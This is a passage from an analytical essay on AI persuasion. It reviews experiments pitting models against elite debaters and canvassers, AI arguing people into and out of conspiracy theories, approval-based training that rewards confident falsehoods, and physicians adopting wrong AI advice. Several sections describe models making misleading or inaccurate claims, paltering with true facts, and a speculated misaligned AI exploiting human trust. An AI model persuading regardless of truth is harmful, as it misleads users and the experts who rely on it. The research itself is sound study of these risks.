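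AI also led on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants. It led by 8.7 points among people who had started out less favourable to the stance and by 3.7 points among those who had started out more favourable. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories and sympathetic listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts, and AI led them by 6.0 points.

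### Speed and length

Human players of some board games have improved by studying AI that beat them, so the researchers tried the same with persuasion. They gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view. It also showed them what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. After two four-hour sessions, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

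The table understates how much coaching helped. The debaters' 4.6-point deficit before coaching comes from an analysis that pools three experiments, while the 4.1-point deficit after coaching compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the second way, the gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, though most of it remained.

AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was limited to roughly human message length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words per reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders write messages of about human length and wait about as long as a debater would before sending them. With these limits, the AI's lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

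AI was therefore no more persuasive than the coached debaters when limited to fifty words and a minute and a half, although matching some of the best debaters in the world is itself impressive. The researchers attribute its lead to the amount of information it could deliver, especially the number of checkable claims, accurate or not.

This affects how far the result applies to experts. In a live chat, a human can't write 300 good words between messages, and the researchers disabled pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. A scientist who wants to convince her colleagues has months to write a paper and can include as many facts as the journal allows. An AI's speed gives it little advantage in a single paper. Speed would help more in the discussion afterwards, where the AI could answer every objection within seconds, and in producing more papers.

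### Donations to charity

People can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured how much money they would donate. After a conversation with an AI, a canvasser or the neutral chatbot, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The charity suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had performed best in the earlier experiments. It was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve in practice.

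Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. Most of this difference came from larger donations, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

These figures come from the revised version of the paper. The first version, from June 2026, reported a lead of 10.8 points, the figure Jack Clark gives in his summary in issue 462 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research. In both versions, the AI did much better than professionals at a task close to their usual job, though the professionals were working in text and asking for at most a pound.

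### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants who had discussed policies gave their opinions again. AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable when participants received another £1 to divide about four and a half months later.

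The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results. But it helps answer the objection that participants merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since such participants would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

Even though the effect decays, it can do harm if experts act on it first. A voter whose opinion drifts back before the election has lost nothing, but a reviewer who recommends a drug trial in the week after a persuasive conversation can't undo the patients' exposure when her confidence fades. People may also talk to the same AI every day, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

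### From online participants to experts

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the results definitive evidence that AI is now better than humans at persuasion in text. That seems fair for conversations like the ones in the experiments, because the comparison with elite debaters is much stronger than anything before it, and AI's lead was consistent across issues, models and kinds of people.

The setting was narrow, though. The participants were paid members of an online panel who chose to take part, and few people outside such a panel will spend 14 minutes on a case for a policy they didn't ask about. They read text, with no voice or face. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may matter less than one would think, since video is only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. They also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might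 have done better than the persuaders they tested.

The persuaders were all strangers to their audience, and this limit matters more for the worry about experts. The researchers note that AI's lead may not hold against people whom the audience already knows and trusts. Scientists hear many of their arguments from colleagues whose past work they have read and whose mistakes they remember. A chemist who has relied on a colleague's measurements for ten years has good reason to listen to him over an anonymous correspondent, however many facts the correspondent can supply.

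The study's nearest evidence on experts compares participants by how much they knew about the issue beforehand. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among those who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more, a reduction of about a quarter. Extrapolating from this to specialists would be rash, because a well-informed member of an online panel still knows much less about a policy than someone who has spent a career on it. AI's advantage might keep shrinking with knowledge, or it might level off. The figures also give only the difference between AI and human persuaders, so they don't show how far either moved the better-informed participants, which is needed to judge how well experts would resist persuasion.

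Another reason the study can't settle the worry is that it asked about policy. Whether Britain should adopt a policy is partly a matter of values, so the researchers had no agreed correct answers to check people's views against. They could measure how far people moved but not whether they moved towards the truth. The results therefore bear on premise 2 but don't measure the likelihood ratio of being convinced.

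### Whether persuasion could become near-irresistible

A nearly irresistible AI persuader would bring almost everyone close to full agreement, whatever they believed at first. The AI in these experiments moved people by an average of about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Forum writers and bloggers have argued for years about whether near-irresistible persuasion is possible.

Sceptics on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, think persuasion has a low skill ceiling. In chess, a few players can beat everyone else almost every time, but in sales, they say, success beyond a basic level of skill depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. They argue that famous politicians, too, often owed their rise to circumstances. People also resist persuasion and adapt to new tricks, unlike a chess position. Some sceptics add that evolution has been improving human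 persuasion for a very long time, because persuasiveness affected who had children, so AI should find it harder to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics.

Scott Alexander takes the opposite side in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), a post about a scenario of rapid AI progress that he helped write. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the most persuasive human were as persuasive as anything can be. He treats charisma as an ordinary skill that follows a bell curve, with someone like Bill Clinton at the far end. How charismatic the top person is depends on how many people there are. If a law of nature set the limit instead, many talented people would be bunched just below it and nobody would stand out.

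The 2026 experiments partly test this reasoning. Human persuaders within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. AI was much more persuasive than they were when it could write at its own speed, but only matched the best of them when it had to write at theirs. The human persuaders were therefore probably limited in large part by how fast a person can think and type. Skill may well have a low ceiling within that limit, as the sceptics say, but the limit doesn't apply to AI.

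Sceptics also argue that persuasion should be difficult to improve through training, because a developer can automatically check millions of answers to mathematics problems but has no easy way to find out whether a message changed someone's mind. The 51% gain from persuasion training in 2025 counts against this argument. So does a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that supported the 2026 experiments. The policy bars researchers from releasing most of the transcripts, partly because records of which conversations worked could be used to train more persuasive models.

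Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, cannot see how advanced AI could fail to be more persuasive than any human. In *the three ai pills* (2026), he points out that it would think faster, know more and be able to watch the other person's every small reaction. If it needed a human presence, it could tell a person what to say through an earpiece. He thinks doubters confuse the claim that persuasion has an upper limit with the claim that humans are already near it. He also thinks they set too high a standard when they ask whether an AI could win over anybody with a single piece of text and no preparation.

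People disagree widely about what a superpersuasive AI could do. In an exchange that Mowshowitz discusses, Adrien Ecoffet asked whether one could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles within ten years for less than $50 billion, using existing construction technology. The policy writer Dean Ball said no. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently persuasive AI could, though it would more or less take over the government of California in the process.

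Both writers make a good case that AI can become more persuasive than the best humans. Neither shows that it could convince nearly anyone of nearly anything, and Alexander explicitly doesn't claim this. He uses "superpersuasion" to mean another step or two beyond a very good salesman or Steve Jobs, and he only weakly predicts that much. He worries that readers will take the word to mean a godlike power of hypnosis and dismiss the idea. He argues from a bell curve that the limit of persuasive ability is probably above the best human's, but the argument doesn't show how far above.

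Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. Some forum writers count bribery, blackmail and drugs as superpersuasion, which makes near-irresistible influence seem much more plausible. These methods are mostly irrelevant to the worry about experts. A bribed toxicologist may say that a compound is safe without being convinced of it, and she can still judge arguments as well as before.

Experts can sometimes check a claim themselves, and a speaker's skill can't easily remove that protection. A chemist who runs a reaction will see whether it works, however eloquent the AI is, and she knows this in advance. Near-irresistible persuasion is least plausible for claims that experts can check this way. It is more plausible where checking would take years, or where the expert has stopped checking because the source is nearly always right.

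*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, develops this last possibility. It argues that people will usually have every reason to trust a powerful AI, because doing so will be in their interest, so a salesman is the wrong comparison. The danger, according to the post, is that people won't notice the few things that are wrong or won't pursue them far enough. Such an AI wouldn't need to be eloquent. None of the contests with debaters and canvassers measured this kind of trust, because the participants didn't know whether they were talking to an AI and had no record of its past answers.

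Whether AI becomes superpersuasive before or after it surpasses human experts also matters. Michael Dickens argued against Birnbaum that AI will know more than human experts by the time it is superpersuasive. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence. The evidence so far from text conversations with laypeople fits Altman's prediction, since the models that beat the debaters were still worse than specialists at much of the specialists' own work. Dickens could still be right about the form of the problem that Birnbaum fears most, near-irresistible persuasion of experts, if that requires an AI that understands their fields better than they do.

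AI is therefore more persuasive than the average person, and by May 2026 it had also become superpersuasive in one setting, text conversations with strangers about policies and small donations. The phrase "far better" in premise 2 somewhat overstates the results for opinions, where AI had about one and a half times the debaters' effect. It is more accurate for donations, where AI had about three times the canvassers' effect. No experiment has come close to showing near-irresistible persuasion, and the researchers in these contests did not set out to persuade experts about their own subjects.

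## Persuasion that does not depend on truth

An AI that convinces experts of more true claims and no more false ones does them no harm, however persuasive it is. According to premise 3, AI will instead convince experts whether or not its claims are true.

The general part of this premise is that AI argues about as successfully for false claims as for true ones. Researchers can test this on anybody, and they have mostly used laypeople. Some studies check the AI's individual statements for accuracy, while others record whether people end up accepting the right conclusion. The likelihood ratio depends only on conclusions, and accurate statements can still lead people to a wrong one. For example, a prosecutor can lead a jury to the wrong verdict using only accurate facts if he leaves out the alibi.

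### A quiz with known answers

In the contests with debaters, nobody could say which side of a policy question was correct. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quiz questions, which have correct answers. An earlier version, also from 2025, listed Schoenegger as first author. In the experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and future events, and earned money for right answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. A random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful.

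| Who argued | Right answers when the persuader argued for the right one | Right answers when the persuader argued for the wrong one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| A paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.8 |

When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 82.4% of the time if it was right and 44.9% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.8. People working alone chose an option 70.2% of the time if it was right and 29.8% if it was wrong, a ratio of 2.4. A quiz taker's choice was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right after Claude had argued for it, but it was still evidence. The pure form of premise 3, in which the ratio is 1, was false for these laypeople. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, and by the same calculation the ratio fell from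 3.0 for people working alone to 2.0 when DeepSeek argued for an answer.

Claude was about twice as successful at persuading people of truths as of falsehoods, measured by the share of answers it could have changed. About 70 in every hundred answers would have been right without Claude. When it tried to mislead people, accuracy fell by 15 points, a net loss of 15 of those 70 right answers. When it tried to help, accuracy rose by 12 points, a net correction of 12 of the 30 wrong answers. Some of that advantage probably comes from guessing, because people who would have answered wrongly were often unsure, and unsure people are easier to move in either direction.

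### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. One participant named the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Each person then talked with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false and very few as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

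The first of their four experiments used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had nearly the same effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to. Participants thought the arguments for the theories were slightly stronger and contained more new information than the arguments against them, perhaps because they had picked theories they already half believed.

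Newer models changed people's beliefs more. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 17.1 when arguing against one. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 and lowered it by 18.5, while Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

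On average, then, truth had no consistent advantage in these conversations, but it did have one among the largest changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people the AI argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and persuaded a smaller number to give one up more completely. This matters for experts because a scientist who becomes slightly more open to a false hypothesis will do much less damage than one who adopts it.

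Truth had a clearer advantage when the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its effect when promoting them fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it tried to promote the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. False conclusions seem harder to defend when the persuader has to stick to facts.

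In each of the three experiments with GPT-4o, the researchers looked separately at the conversations in which the model argued for a theory and selected the quarter with the most accurate claims. Belief in the theories still rose, by 10.7 points without safeguards, 11.5 with the ordinary model and 5.1 when the model was told to be accurate. The model was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. A toxicologist could check every figure in such an argument, find them all correct, and still not know that the AI had left out the most important study.

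### What the number of claims explains

False conclusions may persuade so well because people respond to the number of factual claims they are given and can't check them during a conversation. In their 2026 contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, accurate or not, that a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 such claims at its own speed and about 12 when the researchers limited it to the debaters' pace.

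The researchers compared 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants seemed to have little sense of which claims were wrong. There was almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the participant's impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

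These correlations can't show that more claims cause more persuasion, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. When they throttled the AI, it also wrote fewer words and replied more slowly. Claims predicted persuasion better than words did, which partly addresses this problem, but the difference between 0.89 and 0.75 rests on only 13 averages. A persuader who knows many facts may also choose better ones. The coached debaters' claim count had risen by about 1.6, or 54%, so they must have been making fewer than five claims per conversation. They still tied with a throttled AI that was making 12, so persuasion must also depend on how a persuader uses claims.

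Even if the number of claims does matter, the reason is unclear, because the data fit all three explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. Each claim might add a little, more claims might raise the chance that one of them is what the listener cares about, or listeners might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Trusting long lists would be the most dangerous habit for an expert, because the content of the list would then hardly matter. If people are instead waiting for the one point that bears on their doubts, they may be judging it quite sensibly when they hear it.

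### Making models more persuasive made them less accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments on how accuracy changes when developers try to make models more persuasive. A language model with web search checked 466,769 claims from conversations between 19 models and members of the public, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose.

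The most persuasive instruction was to argue with facts and evidence. It led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and it cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by similar amounts. Without any persuasion training by the researchers, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

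The researchers then trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to copy successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not clearly improve persuasion.

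In the most persuasive combinations of all these methods, AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore have read about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation, and would have had no easy way to tell which were accurate.

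The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Inaccurate claims also had no extra association with persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The conspiracy experiments are consistent with this. When promoting theories, Gemini 3 Pro made many more false claims than Claude Opus 4.6 (89% against 41%) and changed people's beliefs less, although it also more often declined to promote them.

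If errors are only a by-product, developers could make a persuasive model more accurate without making it less persuasive. That would help people who rely on the individual facts. But the model could still produce arguments for false conclusions, since accurate facts can support those too.

### How training on approval can reward convincing errors

A model can learn to make convincing errors without anyone wanting it to mislead people. Developers train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps:

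1. People rate or rank a model's answers.
2. Developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate other answers.
3. Developers adjust the original model so that it gives answers with higher predicted ratings.

In this process, truth matters only if it affects the ratings. When raters notice a mistake, they mark the answer down and the model learns to avoid similar mistakes. But if they miss it and like the answer, training makes such mistakes more common. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that admits doubt, because the confident answer seems more complete. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of earlier research, also warns that this kind of training could find weaknesses in people's judgment that its developers don't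 understand.

Replacing the raters with experts would reduce the problem but not remove it. In an example from forum discussions, a developer who wants an AI to be better at philosophy asks professional philosophers to grade its arguments. This trains the AI to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, but philosophers have no agreed way to check whether a convincing argument is correct.

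Suppose the philosophers are good judges who approve 90% of sound arguments and only 10% of flawed ones. On an easier question, half of the AI's arguments are sound. Out of 1,000 arguments, the philosophers approve 450 sound ones and 50 flawed ones, so 90% of the rewarded arguments are sound. On a very hard question, only 5% of the arguments are sound. The philosophers approve 45 sound arguments and 95 flawed ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to arguments with mistakes they can't see. As the AI learns to make more mistakes like these, the philosophers will approve a growing share of its flawed arguments, and their likelihood ratio will fall from 9 even though they judge as carefully as before.

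Even an AI that pursued exactly the goals its developers intended could give people persuasive but mistaken advice about ethics. One proposed remedy is to penalise the AI whenever it wins approval for a provably wrong answer. Developers could do this in mathematics, but they would have to hope that what the AI learned there carried over to moral philosophy, where most answers cannot be proved.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on approval affects a model's honesty. They used an imaginary online shop in which an assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as 5G support on a phone. The researchers varied whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, told that it lacked the feature, or given no information about it. They compared small Llama models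 before and after training that rewarded immediate satisfaction, as judged by evaluators.

| What the assistant's information showed | Said the product had the feature, before training | Said the product had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before the training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say that the product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so its claim was hardly evidence that the product had the feature. The training hadn't made the model worse at working out the facts. When Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the product, the probabilities it gave to the answers still mostly matched its information. But it had become much more likely to make claims that those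 probabilities didn't support.

The experiment tests how training produces errors, but it didn't measure whether customers believed them. The rates are also a poor guide to current commercial models, which are much larger and aren't trained for immediate satisfaction alone. Still, the experiment supports the worry about the philosophers. A customer who rated the assistant after using the phone for a week would have marked it down for a false claim, but a philosopher who grades a bad argument highly may never discover the mistake.

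### Whether questioning favours the truth

The finding that AI persuades mainly with facts can also be a reason for optimism, since a true conclusion usually has more good evidence behind it than a false one. Human persuaders also set a low standard for accuracy. In the 2026 contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. An official who now hears from lobbyists might hear fewer falsehoods from one of the more accurate models.

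False claims may also become harder to defend as a conversation goes on. In the quiz, people's acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points from first to last. Their acceptance of its right answers didn't clearly decline. DeepSeek showed the same pattern, but acceptance of human persuaders' answers didn't fall for either right or wrong answers. Liu and colleagues think people learned to discount the AI after seeing it argue for something wrong. After staying at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, people accepted Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise.

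But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time in that experiment, so people had many chances to catch it. They would seldom catch an AI that was wrong once in fifty answers. The 60.5% figure combines Claude's right and wrong suggestions, so people who did catch it may also have trusted it less when it was right. That would be a small version of the second harm to experts, in which they protect themselves by ignoring good arguments along with bad ones.

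Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. But the researchers knew exactly which claims to correct and corrected them within minutes. A scientist misled by an AI may wait years for someone to find the error.

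People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after an AI argued against it, but rose by only about 9 points after Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 argued for it. Yet both models had changed private beliefs at least as much when arguing for theories as against them. If scientists are similarly careful about what they publish, some of the false claims they come to believe would never reach their colleagues.

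Experts should be better than these participants at asking questions that expose a false claim. General education gave people only slight protection in the conspiracy experiments, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the subject. A toxicologist reading an argument about liver damage knows which studies it should include and can ask about any that are missing. She loses this advantage when the question is so new that nobody knows which studies should exist. Her questions also give the AI a chance to add more claims, and in the 2026 contests the persuaders who made the most claims generally changed people's minds the most.

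## What AI advice does to doctors' and other professionals' judgment

The people who accepted wrong quiz answers and conspiracy theories were laypeople, but premise 3 is about experts. The closest evidence on experts comes from studies of AI advice, most of them in medicine. In a typical study, a doctor works through cases, sees an AI's recommendation for each, and decides whether to follow it. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often doctors follow good and bad recommendations.

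These studies test premise 3 only indirectly, because advice isn't quite the same as persuasion. In most of them, the AI gives its answer once and doesn't try to persuade the doctor, so an AI that did try might mislead more doctors. But doctors have good reason to trust a diagnostic tool that is usually right, and they might be warier of an AI set up to convince them. The studies could therefore understate or overstate how often a persuasive AI would mislead doctors.

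### Dermatologists and an AI that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after finishing their training. The physicians used CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook, then chooses an answer option. They saw only the chosen option and the passages CORA had relied on, with no argument for the answer.

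Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and decided whether to change their own. The researchers hadn't told them in the invitation that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

Across the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. Of the 46 physicians, 37 did better, 8 did the same, and 1 did worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 6 of those 23 cases CORA had also given the right answer, so wrong answers from CORA don't explain all of the new mistakes.

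The disagreements between physicians and CORA are the most relevant to premise 3. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician adopted CORA's answer 35.4% of the time. Physicians therefore switched to CORA's answer 1.8 times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. This likelihood ratio is above 1, so the pure form of premise 3 was false for these specialists too.

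The ratio depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the passages | Moved when CORA was right | Moved when CORA was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supported the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) | 4.3 |
| At least one supported it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 1.2 |
| All disagreements | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 1.8 |

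Physicians seldom changed their minds when CORA's answer had no apparent support, and when they did, the change was good evidence that CORA was right. This fits the conclusion of *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) that physicians are unlikely to adopt a language model's conclusions in high-risk situations unless they can see the justification. When physicians thought they could see a justification, they resisted only 34.8% of wrong answers, compared with 92% when they saw none, and they gave way to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones.

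Even so, when physicians switched to a supported answer, it was correct 93 times out of 108, or 86%. By Bayes' rule, this is consistent with a ratio of only 1.2 because the odds already favoured CORA by more than 5 to 1. In these disagreements with apparent support, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. The physicians' own judgment added very little to those odds. They were relying on CORA as they would on a good witness. If they had copied every one of its answers, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did by deciding for themselves.

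The physicians would do much worse with a less accurate AI. If it were right in half of its disagreements with them and they gave way as readily as before, only 54% of their switches to supported answers would be correct. Switches to unsupported answers would still be correct 81% of the time, because the physicians relied more on their own judgment in those cases.

Chanda and colleagues think wrong answers looked supported because the passages were on topic. A passage could discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. CORA took its passages from real guidelines and a real textbook, so a physician could have read only accurate statements and still reached a wrong answer. Something similar happened to people when an AI used accurate facts to argue for conspiracy theories, though in this case nobody was trying to mislead the physicians. The researchers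 blame the display of citations rather than the physicians' judgment, but they also say the physicians weren't reliably telling relevant passages from conclusive ones, which sounds like a failure of judgment too.

Both wrong-advice rates are based on small numbers of physicians. If one more physician had given way to an unsupported wrong answer, the count would have been 3 of 25 and the ratio 2.8 instead of 4.3. The 95% confidence interval for resistance to supported wrong answers runs from 17% to 53%, so even if the 76.9% were exact, the true ratio could be from about 0.9 to 1.6.

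The researchers also didn't assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random. The two groups contain different questions, and the wrong answers for which CORA found plausible passages may have been harder to reject for other reasons. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been partly convinced and read the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these explanations by pairing right and wrong answers with conclusive, merely relevant and contradictory passages.

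The study also had no group that looked things up in the ordinary way, so some of the improvement may have come from physicians thinking again. They were answering exam-style questions, not treating patients, and the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, which a doctor would normally use to judge a source. Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that a clinic could run on its own machines, chose the answers. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but those that remained might be at least as hard to spot.

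### Deliberately wrong advice

Other researchers have planted errors in the advice so that they have more wrong recommendations to study and can randomly assign who receives them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

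The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's first choice of diagnosis was right, by an adjusted 18.3 points. Only half of the cases came with erroneous recommendations, so the loss on those cases was probably much larger than these averages. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups used the advice, although they didn't have to.

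The trial had no group without AI, so the difference combines two effects. Physicians given flawed advice may have abandoned correct diagnoses, but on three cases they also lacked the good advice the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did compare advice with no advice. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

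Explaining AI advice doesn't reliably stop its errors from misleading doctors. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

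A signal about each recommendation seems to help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation's accuracy, averaged from three other language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings could help physicians tell the three bad recommendations from the three good ones, which a general warning about AI could not do. The ratings would be much less useful if all the models made the same mistake.

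*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which wrong advice did far less damage. Pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI called PulmoFoundation. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120, or 10%, a pathologist made a harmful mistake by adopting it, compared with the 35% of wrong answers that moved the dermatology physicians. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the pathologists may have got some of the 120 wrong even without the AI. But the pathologists could also check the prediction against the tissue itself, whereas the dermatology physicians had only a written case and the passages that CORA had chosen.

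Doctors also make the opposite mistake of being too hard to convince, and can lose accuracy by ignoring advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that giving physicians access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed well by itself. Bokov and colleagues describe two later trials in which AI improved physicians' work, but physicians with AI still didn't clearly do better than AI alone.

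### Consultants who questioned the AI

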